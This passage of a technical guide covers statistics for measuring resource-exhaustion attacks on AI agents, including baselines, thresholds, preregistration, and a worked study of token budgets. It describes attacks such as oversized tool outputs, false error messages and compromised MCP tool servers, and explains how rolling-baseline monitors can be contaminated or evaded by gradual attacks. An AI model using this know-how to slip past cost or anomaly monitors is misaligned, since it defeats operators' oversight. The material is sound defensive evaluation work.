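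The balance reversed in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, where repeated trials of one scenario varied more than different scenarios did on all nine measures of quality. Scenarios accounted for at most 31% of the variance, against 92% for tasks in the cost example. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the ratio for one measure holds for another. A small pilot with several runs of each task can establish the ratio for the agent being evaluated.

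Some repeats are still necessary, because with one run per task nobody can tell whether an expensive run reflects a hard task or bad luck. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that more tasks improve the estimate of variation between tasks, while more trials of each task improve the estimate of variation within tasks. A practical compromise is to run most tasks once and a random subset, perhaps 20 of the 200, four or five times. If an operator's agent does the same invoice check thousands of times a day, its baseline needs repeats of that one task.

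The formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. If the claim is only about these 200 tasks, the task term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.3/√200 = 0.021. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example with success rates. Its baseline agent made two sets of 512 runs on the same 128 coding tasks, and succeeded in 103 runs of the first set and 97 of the second. The estimated run-to-run standard deviation was 1.01 percentage points, while the usual formula for independent runs gives 1.75. The total varied so little because the agent failed 83 of the tasks in all eight attempts and solved 10 in all eight. A different set of 128 tasks could still give a quite different rate.

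Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce run-to-run variation, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions. A baseline made that way would also describe a different agent from the one in use. Fixing the random seed may not remove the variation either. The service that Smékal used accepted a seed but returned different outputs when given the same seed again.

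### Why repeats do not count as independent runs

If an evaluator treated the 50 × 4 design as 200 independent runs, the calculated standard error would be √(1.09/200) = 0.074, about half the true 0.143. It would be too low because runs of the same task tend to have similar costs, so after the first run of a task, the other three add little information about what other tasks cost. The 200 runs give an estimate of the average only about as precise as 53 runs of different tasks would (1.09/0.02045).

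The problem is common in evaluations of language models. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, was about three times as large as the one calculated by treating all questions as independent. For an average, the evaluator can average the runs within each task, then calculate the standard error from the task averages. For a median or a percentile, the evaluator can repeatedly draw whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculate the statistic each time. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent.

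Frequent scheduled jobs raise the same problem, because all the runs of one job are repeats of one task.

### What pairing adds

Differences between tasks matter much less if the clean and attacked runs use the same tasks. Subtracting the clean log cost from the attacked log cost for each task cancels the task effect, because it is the same in both. Only the two run effects remain. With 200 tasks and one run of each kind per task, the standard error of the average difference is

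√(2 × 0.3² / 200) = 0.03

If the clean runs used 200 tasks and the attacked runs used a different 200, the standard error would be √(2 × 1.09/200) = 0.104. The margin of error on the attack's effect would then be about 23%, compared with about 6% with pairing. An unpaired design would need about 2,400 tasks in each group to reach the paired design's standard error of 0.03.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka approximate the number of runs needed in each group as 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)². That many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 10% increase in cost, an evaluator would need about 160 tasks with pairing, or about 1,900 in each group without it.

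Matching tasks by difficulty is a poor substitute for using the same tasks. Bai and colleagues found that experts' difficulty ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with token use. Of the tasks that the experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

The figure of 0.03 depends on the attack having the same proportional effect on every task, which is unlikely. In Smékal's experiment, cutting a task's description down to a short user story raised the cost by between 13% and 24% on four tasks and by 115% on the fifth. If τ is the standard deviation of the log effect between tasks, the standard error of the paired difference becomes

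√((τ² + 2σ²_run / R) / T)

Smékal's five effects imply a τ of about 0.27, which would raise the standard error from 0.030 to 0.036. For an attack that multiplies the cost of some tasks by 3 and others by 20, τ could be around 1 and the standard error 0.077. More repeats would barely reduce this standard error, so the evaluator would need more tasks. A single average would also summarise such an attack poorly, so the evaluator should show the spread of effects beside it.

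Very large effects need few runs. If the natural log of cost has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3, two clean runs of the same task will differ in cost by more than a factor of 2.3 only about 5% of the time. Run-to-run noise therefore cannot plausibly explain an attacked run that costs 600 times as much as its clean partner. A large sample still helps to estimate how the effect varies from task to task, and it is essential when the attack adds only 10% or 20% to the cost.

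### The price of a threshold in the tail

A monitor that flags unusually expensive runs needs an upper percentile, which takes far more data to estimate than an average. Suppose an operator wants to flag at most 1% of clean runs and sets the threshold at the cost of the most expensive baseline run. Each clean run has a 99% chance of falling below the true 99th percentile, so the chance that all n baseline runs do is 0.99ⁿ. With 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that the operator unknowingly sets the threshold too low.

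To be 95% confident that the largest run lies above the true 99th percentile, the operator needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

which means 299 independent clean runs. The same calculation gives 59 runs for the 95th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it holds for token counts and tool calls as well as for cost.

These are minimums, and they protect only against setting the threshold too low. In the example with a median of $1, the true 99th percentile is $11.35, but the most expensive of 299 runs would typically cost about $19. If that cost became the threshold, an attacked run that cost $15 would not raise an alarm. Estimating the percentile more closely takes a larger sample. Even in 1,000 clean runs, the number that exceed the true 99th percentile averages ten but could easily be anywhere from 5 to 17.

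A threshold of this kind also produces many false alarms in a busy system. If an agent makes 10,000 clean runs a day, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 100. Cutting that to ten a day with the same confidence would take the 2,995 baseline runs.

All these numbers hold only if the runs are independent and represent the agent's real mix of tasks, and repeated runs of a few tasks fall far short of this. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks are always very long. A baseline of 299 randomly chosen tasks will almost certainly include at least one of them. A baseline of ten randomly chosen tasks with 30 runs each is about the same size, but has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of including none. In that case, the monitor would raise an alarm on nearly every long task, and repeating the same ten tasks more times would not help.

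## Fixing the baseline and the analysis before the first attacked run

Evaluators who choose their analysis after seeing the attacked runs can often make the same attack look strong or harmless, with a reasonable argument for either choice. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Its simulation tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the opposite effect.

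Evaluators face a similar range of choices in an attack evaluation. The remedy is to make those choices before the attack onset and record them with a date that other people can check.

### What goes into the record

| Entry | What to write down | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, access date and settings such as temperature | Comparing two models that share a name |
| Harness and prompts | Software version and the full text of every prompt | Mistaking the effect of a rewording for the attack's |
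| Tools and their data | Tool versions, descriptions and a copy of the data behind them | Blaming the attack for a longer ledger or slower search |
| Tasks | The list, how the evaluator chose it, and the number and order of runs | Dropping tasks on which the attack failed |
| Limits | Maximum turns, time, tokens, retries and delegation depth | Giving attacked runs more room to grow |
| Price table | A dated price for each kind of token and each paid tool | Counting a price rise as damage |
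| Clean traces | Every clean run, including failures, with the provider's usage records | Removing expensive clean runs later |
| Exclusion rules | The faults that invalidate a run, and the evidence required | Discarding inconvenient runs |
| Statistics | The main measure, the comparison, the interval and the treatment of capped runs | Picking whichever statistic shows the largest effect |
| Thresholds | The values and the rule that produced them | Moving the line to catch a known attack |
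| Stopping conditions | The planned number of runs and any reason to end early | Stopping when the result looks good |
| Pilot history | The prompts, models and attacks already tried | Presenting the best of many attempts as the only one |

The pilot history comes from Vaccaro's template. Someone who tried 15 prompts before choosing one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but may have chosen it because it gave the expected result.

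Exclusion rules are safest when they are based on events that the attack cannot cause, such as a power cut on the test machine. Excluding every run longer than ten minutes would remove many runs that a successful attack had prolonged. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, also calls for the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks to be stated in advance.

Stopping conditions matter because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an attack has no effect, and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14%. The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs and test once at the end.

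A sequential test allows early stopping without this problem. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses one to check whether an agent's success rate has fallen after an update. Each run moves a score towards "unchanged" or "worse", and testing ends when the score crosses one of two boundaries set beforehand. Such a test needs about 55 runs on average to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with error rates of 5% and 10%, while a fixed-size test needs about 100. The sequential test requires a yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator interested in cost could record whether each run's cost exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs.

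The evaluator can also plan decisions that depend on the pilot's results, provided they write down the rule before running the pilot. For example, the rule might be to double the turn limit for both groups and start again if more than 5% of clean pilot runs reach the limit.

### What a hash can and cannot show

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a value of 64 characters, which begins 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same value.

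Before the first attacked run, the evaluator computes a hash of the complete record and publishes the hash somewhere with trustworthy dates, such as a public registry. The record itself can stay private until the evaluation ends. Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the hash and, if it matches the published one, confirm that the record hasn't changed since that date. If the evaluator also publishes a separate hash for each file, a mismatch shows which file has changed.

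The hash cannot show that the record is true or complete. A trace from an attacked run can be hashed just as validly as one from a clean run. An evaluator could also hash ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, though this is easier to notice if a public registry lists every submission. Or they could finish the attacked runs first and then register a plan to fit them, which the provider's dated usage records can help to expose. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the evaluator can hash only its name and settings, because they have no access to the model itself.

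Hashes are also useful when a plan has to change. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, registered the hash of their plan for testing one detector before its first call. They then amended the plan five times, hashing each amendment before analysing any of that detector's results. One amendment added a comparison because the planned one turned out to be impossible to pass. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of autonomous research agents, amended its plan after the results of three runs had been seen, so that the pilot would count as the first run. It disclosed the timing, so readers can give this change less weight than one made before any results.

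### Runs for fitting, for thresholds and for testing

A baseline that includes thresholds needs three separate sets of runs. The evaluator uses the first set, all clean, to estimate the usual level and spread of each measure. The second set, also clean, shows how far new runs stray from those estimates, and the evaluator sets the thresholds accordingly. The third set contains both clean and attacked runs, and nothing may change once it begins.

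The fitting runs are a poor guide to thresholds because the estimates match them unusually well. New clean runs tend to lie further from the baseline, so a threshold that flags 1% of the fitting runs may flag 3% of later ones. The test set also needs its own clean runs to measure the real false-alarm rate, because the evaluator chose the threshold to give a certain rate on the second set.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this kind of loss for attacked runs. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacked runs used in training. On new runs, one detector caught 77.1% and another caught 68.2%.

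All runs of a task belong in the same set. If repeats of one invoice check appear in all three sets, the thresholds will look reliable even if they fail on every other task. Closely related tasks should also stay together.

### A worked case: *Bounded Autonomy*

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divided 569 tasks this way, keeping related tasks together, into 354 for training, 88 for validation and 127 for testing. The tasks come from five domains of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle requests like those an airline or a telephone company receives.

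Their defence divides each task into subtasks and gives each subtask a token budget only once. If the agent uses it up, the harness stops normal work and allows a limited recovery attempt. The budget depends on a reference demand, the number of tokens that clean runs suggest a subtask may need. Chen and colleagues calibrated it separately for each model and domain:

1. They ran the training tasks without an attack and recorded the token credit each subtask needed. Only complete, verified runs counted as full observations.
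2. They took the most demanding subtask of each task and found the 95th percentile of these values, which gave a starting estimate.
3. They divided the tasks into five groups. For each group, they recalculated the estimate from the other four and recorded how far each omitted task exceeded it or fell short.
4. They ranked these n differences and selected the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
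5. They added this difference to the starting estimate for all the training tasks.

The third step treats each task as new when measuring the method's error. The result is a fixed number of tokens, and the harness adds a 2% margin to it. If the first model call alone could need more than the reference demand, the harness uses that larger amount instead. Chen and colleagues chose the remaining settings on the validation tasks and froze everything before the test.

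The fourth step shows how a small sample limits a threshold. The telecom domain has 210 training tasks, so the method selects the 201st difference. The airline domain has only 23, so the method selects the largest difference, and a single task can determine the adjustment. The method also counts an unfinished task as infinitely demanding, so one such task would leave the airline domain without a valid reference. With fewer than 19 tasks, the required position does not exist. The Mock domain has only three training tasks, yet the paper reports results for it. These results have little influence on the total because Mock supplies only three of the 127 test tasks.

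To measure the attacks, Chen and colleagues compared the full defence with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets. Both agents had the same test tasks, starting states, random seeds and outer limits. Each of three attacks had a matching clean condition. These are the results for Qwen at the strongest setting of each attack:

| Condition | Tokens without budgets | Ratio to clean | Tokens with budgets | Ratio to clean |
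|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 179,400 | 1.00 | 179,800 | 1.00 |
| Added text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 1.53 | 212,800 | 1.18 |
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | 5.09 | about 211,000 | 1.17 |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 1.22 | 207,200 | 1.15 |

The clean row shows that the defence added almost no overhead without an attack, at least in the overall average, and both agents completed 76% of the clean tasks. With a second model, DeepSeek, oversized outputs raised token use about 5.2-fold without budgets and 1.4-fold with them.

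The smaller differences are much less certain. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but using the earlier planning figure of 0.3 for run-to-run variation in log cost, the margin of error with 127 pairs would be about 7%. The budgets reduced token use under false errors by 5%, which could be noise. Run-to-run variation cannot plausibly explain the fivefold increase from oversized outputs.

Token totals also leave out some of the damage. Without budgets, false errors raised token use by only 22%, but the success rate fell from 76% to 43%, so tokens per completed task rose 2.2-fold, from about 236,000 to 508,000. Against the added text, the defence saved tokens partly because the agent left more tasks unfinished. The success rate was 43% with the defence and 57% without budgets.

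### Which ratio to report

Even with the same runs, "the increase" can refer to several numbers. In this invented example, an agent attempts five tasks with and without an attack:

| Task | Clean calls | Attacked calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 60 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| E | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |

The median clean count is 10 and the median attacked count is 60, so the ratio of medians is 6. The median of the paired ratios is 3. Dividing the attacked total by the clean total gives 315/166, or 1.9.

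When each task has a clean and an attacked run, the median of paired ratios best describes the effect on a typical task. Here, the ratio of medians compares task C's clean run with task B's attacked run, so it partly reflects a difference between tasks. It is still useful when the two groups contain different tasks drawn from the same population. The ratio of totals is the right choice for measuring the operator's extra load, but it can be small even when the relative increase on short tasks is large. The record should name one of these as the main result.

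The plan should cover the upper tail as well as the median. One method is to freeze the 95th percentile of the clean runs and count how many attacked runs exceed it. If the attack had no effect, about 10 of 200 runs would exceed it, so a count of 30 would mean the attack had made such runs about three times as common. This proportion is easier to estimate than the attacked runs' own 99th percentile, which depends on two or three of the 200 runs.

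Every ratio also needs a confidence interval. For the median of paired ratios, the evaluator can sort the ratios and, with 20 independent tasks, use the 6th and 15th as the ends of an interval with about 96% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. For totals and upper percentiles, the evaluator can resample whole tasks. If an interval runs from 0.9 to 4, the attack may have had no effect or quadrupled the cost, so the verdict should be "inconclusive". Bhardwaj's AgentAssay includes this verdict alongside pass and fail.

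### Runs that reach a limit

Suppose an agent normally makes 5 tool calls on a task and makes 200 under attack, where the limit is 200. The correct result is an increase of "at least 40×", because the harness stopped the attacked run, as happened to attacked runs in *OverServe*. Without the limit, the agent might have made 201 calls or 2,000.

If only the clean run is capped, the true reference amount may be larger, so the calculated ratio is a maximum. If both runs are capped, the pair provides no information about the ratio. A time limit has the same effect as a cap. A run that times out after 130 calls would have made at least that many, so its ratio to the clean count is at least 26.

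Capping runs at a call limit often leaves the median unchanged. For example, if seven attacked runs make 60, 90, 120, 150, 200, 200 and 200 calls, and the last three were stopped by a limit of 200, the median is 150 however many calls those three would have made. The 30× increase over a clean count of 5 is therefore exact. The mean of 146 is a lower bound, because the capped runs might have made more calls. If a fourth run had reached the limit, the median would also be a lower bound.

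Chen and colleagues follow the same principle when they treat interrupted clean runs as lower bounds or unknown values. Dropping capped runs would be worse than keeping them at 200, because it would remove the attack's largest effects.

### Excluded runs and selected attacks

Applying the same exclusion rule to clean and attacked runs can still distort the comparison. Abbasi and colleagues removed runs with fewer than two tool calls from one of their datasets, which excluded 236 of 628 clean runs (38%) but only 70 of 2,364 hijacked ones (3%). In a study that compared the average number of tool calls per run, such a rule would raise the clean average far more than the attacked one and make an attack look weaker. They disclose the imbalance and note that it shapes their set of clean runs.

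Keeping only the successful runs in *Bounded Autonomy* would also affect the two conditions unequally, discarding 57% of the unprotected agent's runs under false errors and 24% of its clean runs.

Dropping the runs in which the attack never took effect can change the result just as much. Suppose an attack raises the number of calls from 5 to 100 in 30 of 100 runs and leaves the other 70 at 5. The average across all runs is 33.5 calls, or 6.7 times the original 5. Among the affected runs alone, it is 20 times. The second figure is useful only if it is reported with the share of runs affected, here 30%.

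The 20× figure is misleading if the evaluator uses cost to decide which runs were affected. Suppose an attack does nothing, and the task's log cost has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3. About half the attacked runs will cost more than the clean median by chance, and if the evaluator keeps only those, their geometric mean will be about 27% above it. It is better to define an affected run by a recorded event, such as the agent calling the malicious tool. This is still imperfect, because longer tasks give the agent more chances to call the tool.

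Choosing the strongest of many attacks creates a similar illusion. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 attacks that have no effect, comparing ten attacked runs with ten clean runs of the same task for each. With the same variation in cost, the best of the 20 will appear to raise the cost by about 28% on average, but new runs of that attack would show roughly no increase. The evaluator should therefore search for the strongest attack on tasks outside the test set, report the result from fresh runs of the selected attack, and record how many attacks were tried.

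### Four measures at once

An evaluator who tests cost, latency, tool calls and delegation depth separately has four chances of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

or 18.5%. The four measures often rise together, so the true figure will usually be lower. If they always moved in perfect step, it would be 5%.

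The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by four and require each test to reach the 1.25% level. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% however the measures are related. It also shows which measure changed. However, each test misses more small effects.

AgentAssay uses a less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, when it tests several scenarios. With four scenarios, the evaluator sorts the p-values (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the attack had no effect) and compares the smallest with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, then 5%/2 and 5%, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. P-values of 0.4%, 1.5%, 2% and 30% would give three significant results, compared with one at the fixed level of 1.25%.

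A joint test asks instead whether the measures as a group have changed. AgentAssay summarises each run as 14 numbers, including its cost, its length and how deeply its tool calls are nested. It then applies Hotelling's test, which calculates

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clean and attacked runs, d is the list of differences between their averages, and S describes how much the measures vary and how closely they move together. In effect, dividing by S gives a difference more weight when it breaks the usual relationship between measures.

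With four measures and 200 runs in each group, T² has to exceed about 9.6 for significance at the 5% level. Suppose cost and tool calls have a correlation of 0.9, and neither latency nor depth has changed or is correlated with them. Three invented results show how the methods differ:

| Change, in standard errors | T² | Joint test | Separate tests at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost up 1.5, tool calls down 1.5 | 45 | Alarm | No alarm |
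| Cost up 1.5, tool calls up 1.5 | 2.4 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Latency up 3, nothing else changed | 9 | No alarm | Alarm |

In the first row, each change is small, but cost and tool calls move in opposite directions, which almost never happens in clean runs. An attack that inflates hidden reasoning could produce this pattern. In the third row, the joint test misses a clear change in one measure because it combines four. The extra measures in a 14-number summary make this worse.

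Hotelling's test also assumes more than the separate corrections do. The runs must be independent, the measures should vary in a similar way in both groups, and the averages should follow something close to a bell curve. Costs with long tails therefore need a log transform or large samples. Delegation depth is awkward because it may be 0 in most runs. If it is 0 in every run, its variance is zero and the formula fails. The formula above is for two separate groups, so with paired tasks the evaluator should apply the one-sample version of the test to the differences within each pair.

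The dividing rule needs only a valid test for each measure, so it is the safer default for four measures. The joint test can be a planned addition when unusual combinations of values matter.

The evidence for AgentAssay's joint test is still limited. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of 86% for the joint test (79% in another passage and a figure) and zero for tests of the success rate. The success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no change in it to detect. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation, so the 86% isn't yet a measure of how often the joint test would catch a known change. Bhardwaj also notes that the experiments don't cover deliberate manipulation of agents.

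### Precision depends on how common attacks are

If a monitor will use the frozen threshold, its operator will want to know the precision, which is the share of alarms that point to real attacks. A test set with many attacks can make precision look far better than it will be in use. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 detector evaluations. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

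If π is the share of attacked runs, then

precision = π · caught / (π · caught + (1 − π) · false alarms)

where "caught" is the share of attacked runs that the detector flags and "false alarms" is the share of clean runs that it flags. One detector in their own tests caught 77.1% of hijacked runs and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.879, which means that it scored a random hijacked run above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. These rates give very different precision at different shares:

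| Share of attacked runs | Precision |
|---|---|
| 86% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 16% | 43% |
| 2% | 7.6% |

Every row uses the same detector. If 2% of runs are attacked, 1,000 runs contain 20 attacked runs and 980 harmless ones. The detector catches about 15 of the attacked runs and flags about 188 of the harmless ones, so an analyst would look through roughly 12 false alarms for every attack caught.

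Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of a set that was harder to tell from attacks. At the same 2% share, its precision was 11.7% with only the ordinary runs and 3.9% with only the harder ones. These runs come from a synthetic benchmark of hijacked agents, so the exact rates won't carry over to resource attacks, but the formula still applies.

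The record should therefore state the share of attacked runs the operator expects. The results should report the catch rate and, separately, the false-alarm rate for each kind of clean run. Another operator can then put their own mix of work and guess at π into the formula.

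## Why changing the baseline after an attack has started invalidates the comparison

The effect of an attack is the difference between how an agent behaves with the attack and how it would have behaved in the same circumstances without it. No single run can show both. If a malicious tool was present, nobody can count the tool calls the agent would have made in its absence. The baseline estimates that missing behaviour, and comparing attacked runs with the baseline makes sense only while it continues to do so.

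In an invented example, clean runs of a task average 20 tool calls and attacked runs average 30. Let A be the average under attack, C the average the agent would have had without it, and B the average of the baseline. Then

true ratio = A / C = 30/20 = 1.5

measured ratio = A / B

The measured ratio is correct when B equals C. In any real evaluation, B differs a little from C by chance, but this error shrinks as the evaluator adds clean runs. If the attack or its results can influence B, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove the error.

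Three faults can separate B from C. Attacked runs can get into the baseline (contamination). The evaluator can choose a new baseline after seeing the results. Or someone can change the conditions for the clean runs but not for the attacked ones, or the reverse. Each fault can make the same attack look weaker or stronger than it is:

| Fault | Effect hidden | Effect exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Half the baseline runs contain the same attack and average 30 calls: 30/25 = 1.2 | Half contain a different attack, which makes the agent give up after 10 calls: 30/15 = 2.0 |
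| New baseline chosen after the results | The evaluator picks a busy week that averaged 24 calls: 30/24 = 1.25 | The evaluator picks a quiet week that averaged 17 calls: 30/17 = 1.8 |
| Conditions changed on one side | Only the attacked runs have a new call limit, and they average 21: 21/20 = 1.05 | Only the clean runs have the new limit, and they average 16: 30/16 = 1.9 |

Freezing the baseline prevents contamination and late selection, but not a one-sided change, because someone can still alter the harness or its limits after the freeze.

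A comparison with one of these faults may still be roughly accurate. An evaluator who replaces a poor baseline with a better one after seeing the results may well get a more accurate ratio. But readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether this has happened, and an evaluator who picked the new baseline for its flattering result could give the same reasons for the change.

### How a rolling baseline absorbs an attack

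Suppose a monitor keeps a rolling baseline of the latest 100 runs and raises an alarm when a run exceeds their mean by more than three standard deviations. Tool calls follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 in both clean and attacked runs. At first the baseline is clean, so the threshold is 20 + 3 × 3 = 29 calls, and the monitor catches about 63% of attacked runs. Then every new run is attacked, and the attacked runs gradually replace the clean ones:

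| Attacked runs among the 100 | Baseline mean | Measured ratio | Alarm threshold | Attacked runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.50 | 29.0 | 63% |
| 10 | 21 | 1.43 | 33.7 | 11% |
| 20 | 22 | 1.36 | 37.0 | 1% |
| 50 | 25 | 1.20 | 42.5 | almost none |
| 100 | 30 | 1.00 | 39.0 | 0.1% |

Ten attacked runs in the baseline lower the measured ratio by only 5%, but they cut the alarm's catch rate from 63% to 11%, because contamination raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. When half the runs are attacked, one half lies about 5 calls below the mean and the other about 5 above, so the standard deviation is √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 and the threshold is 25 + 3 × 5.8 = 42.5.

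By the last row, the baseline looks normal again because its standard deviation is back to 3 and the measured ratio is exactly 1, even though every run makes 50% more calls than it would without the attack.

For averages, the loss follows a simple formula. If r is the true ratio and c is the share of attacked runs in the baseline,

measured ratio = r / (1 + c(r − 1))

If a fraction c of the baseline runs were attacked in the same way as the test runs, the measured increase can't exceed 1/c, however strong the attack. With 10% of the baseline contaminated, the limit is a tenfold increase. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports a 658-fold increase, which would appear as about 87-fold if 1% of its baseline runs had been attacked.

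Keeping flagged runs out of the baseline slows the contamination but doesn't stop it, because attacked runs that escape the alarm still get in. At the original threshold, 37% of attacked runs escape, and these average about 27 calls. Once 20 of them are among the 100 baseline runs, the threshold has risen to about 33 calls and the alarm catches only about one attacked run in seven. Excluding flagged runs also removes the occasional unusually long clean run, which makes the recorded tail of clean behaviour too short.

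A rolling baseline is even worse at detecting gradual attacks. If an attack adds one tool call per run every 20 runs, the agent goes from 20 calls per run to 70 after 1,000 runs. But the average of the latest 100 runs lags only about 50 runs behind, so a new run is typically 2.5 calls above the baseline mean, while the threshold is about 10 above it. Each run therefore has about a 0.6% chance of raising the alarm. With the threshold frozen at 29 calls, that chance would reach 50% after 180 runs.

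Monitors that learn from recent data are commonly used. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, describe one in OpenSearch, an open-source system for searching and monitoring logs. The monitor scores new data by how strongly they deviate from past behaviour. Henshaw and Karmakar note that attackers may spread their activity over time so that it deviates less. Earlier research also studied how attackers can corrupt the data that anomaly detectors learn from.

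### Why robust statistics are only a partial remedy

One could object that the monitor in this example uses the wrong statistics. A few extreme values can greatly change a mean or standard deviation but barely change a median. An evaluator who expects some contamination could therefore use medians and leave the attacked runs in the baseline.

This works fairly well for the middle of the distribution. If all attacked runs lie above all clean ones and make up a share c of the baseline, the baseline's percentile p is really the clean runs' percentile

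p / (1 − c)

as long as p is less than 1 − c. With 20% contamination, the apparent median is the clean runs' 62.5th percentile (0.5/0.8). In the tool-call example, that moves the median from 20 to about 21, whereas the mean moves to 22. The measured ratio would be 1.43, which is close enough to 1.5 for many purposes.

The same formula shows why high percentiles are so sensitive to contamination. With 0.5% contamination, the apparent 99th percentile is about the clean 99.5th. With just over 1%, it lies among the attacked runs, so those runs determine the threshold meant to detect them. At 2%, the threshold in the example rises from 27 calls to about 30, and the share of attacked runs that exceed it falls from 84% to about half.

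An alarm can also use robust estimates of both the centre and the spread. One version replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which gives the same value as the standard deviation for a bell curve. The two alarms start out identical:

| Share of baseline runs attacked | Caught with mean and standard deviation | Caught with robust estimates |
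|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% | 11% | 41% |
| 20% | 1% | 14% |

The robust alarm is better, and an operator who has to use a rolling baseline should probably prefer it. But at 20% contamination it still loses more than three quarters of its catch rate. If the attack is present in more than half the runs, the median itself is an attacked value.

Cutting off the most extreme runs before calculating a percentile creates a different problem. If the operator removes the top 2% of a baseline that was clean all along, the 99th percentile of what remains is only the 97th percentile of clean behaviour. The monitor then flags 3% of clean runs instead of 1%. To choose the right amount to trim, the operator would need to know the share of attacked runs, which the baseline was meant to help determine.

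### When nobody knows when the attack began

An operator of a live agent may learn of an attack weeks after it began, and then has to decide which part of the log the attack did not affect.

Some detectors assume that no attack is under way while the baseline is recorded. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for intruders in computer logs by comparing the behaviour of programs, files and network connections with profiles learned from benign activity. The paper explicitly assumes a short benign period in which to set up the profiles. The assumption is reasonable for a new machine on an isolated network, but an agent's old log can't confirm it, because an attack already under way when the log began looks like routine behaviour.

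A long record of good behaviour doesn't establish when an attack began. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites a published package, used to connect agents to tools, that stayed clean through fifteen releases before an update began secretly sending the messages it processed to an outside address. If an operator discovers such a change a month late, the last month of the log looks like normal history even though it was recorded during the attack.

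A gap between the baseline and the test period gives some protection. Suppose the agent makes the same number of runs every day, and on day 60 someone notices that it has been using its tools more heavily. The attack actually began on day 51. The operator compares the runs after day 60 with a 40-day baseline, which could end on different days:

| Last day of the baseline | Share of baseline attacked | Measured ratio |
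|---|---|---|
| 60 (no gap) | 25% | 1.33 |
| 55 | 12.5% | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 45 | 0% | 1.50 |

The operator leaves the days in the gap out of both groups, because nobody can tell which group they belong to. Ideally, the operator sets the length of the gap from evidence other than the agent's resource use, such as the date on which a suspicious tool was installed or updated. An operator who tries many gaps and keeps the one with the largest ratio has chosen the baseline after seeing the results, even though doing so contaminates no data.

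Calculating the ratio for a few dates listed in advance is still useful. In the table, the ratio stops rising once the baseline ends before the onset, which suggests that a gap of ten days is long enough. If the ratio kept changing however far back the baseline went, the cause could be a gradual attack or an ordinary change in the agent's work, and it might not be possible to tell which from the log alone.

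A longer gap also makes the baseline older. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated groups of cooperating agents and compared their later behaviour with their first 20 interactions. Detectable differences appeared after a median of 73 interactions, without any attack. Simulated results are weak evidence about real agents, but these illustrate how an old baseline can make ordinary change look like an attack. Rath's method is still sensible for monitoring. It keeps the first 20 interactions as the reference and moves forward only the 50-interaction window compared with them.

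If the attack was present throughout the log, no gap helps, and the operator has to make new clean runs, for example in an isolated copy of the system without the suspected tool.

### A baseline from the first calls of a session

In *TrustShiftProbe*, for example, the defence depends on when the attack begins. The attacks come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A compromised server, the program that provides the tools, returns genuine results at first and manipulated ones after a certain number of calls.

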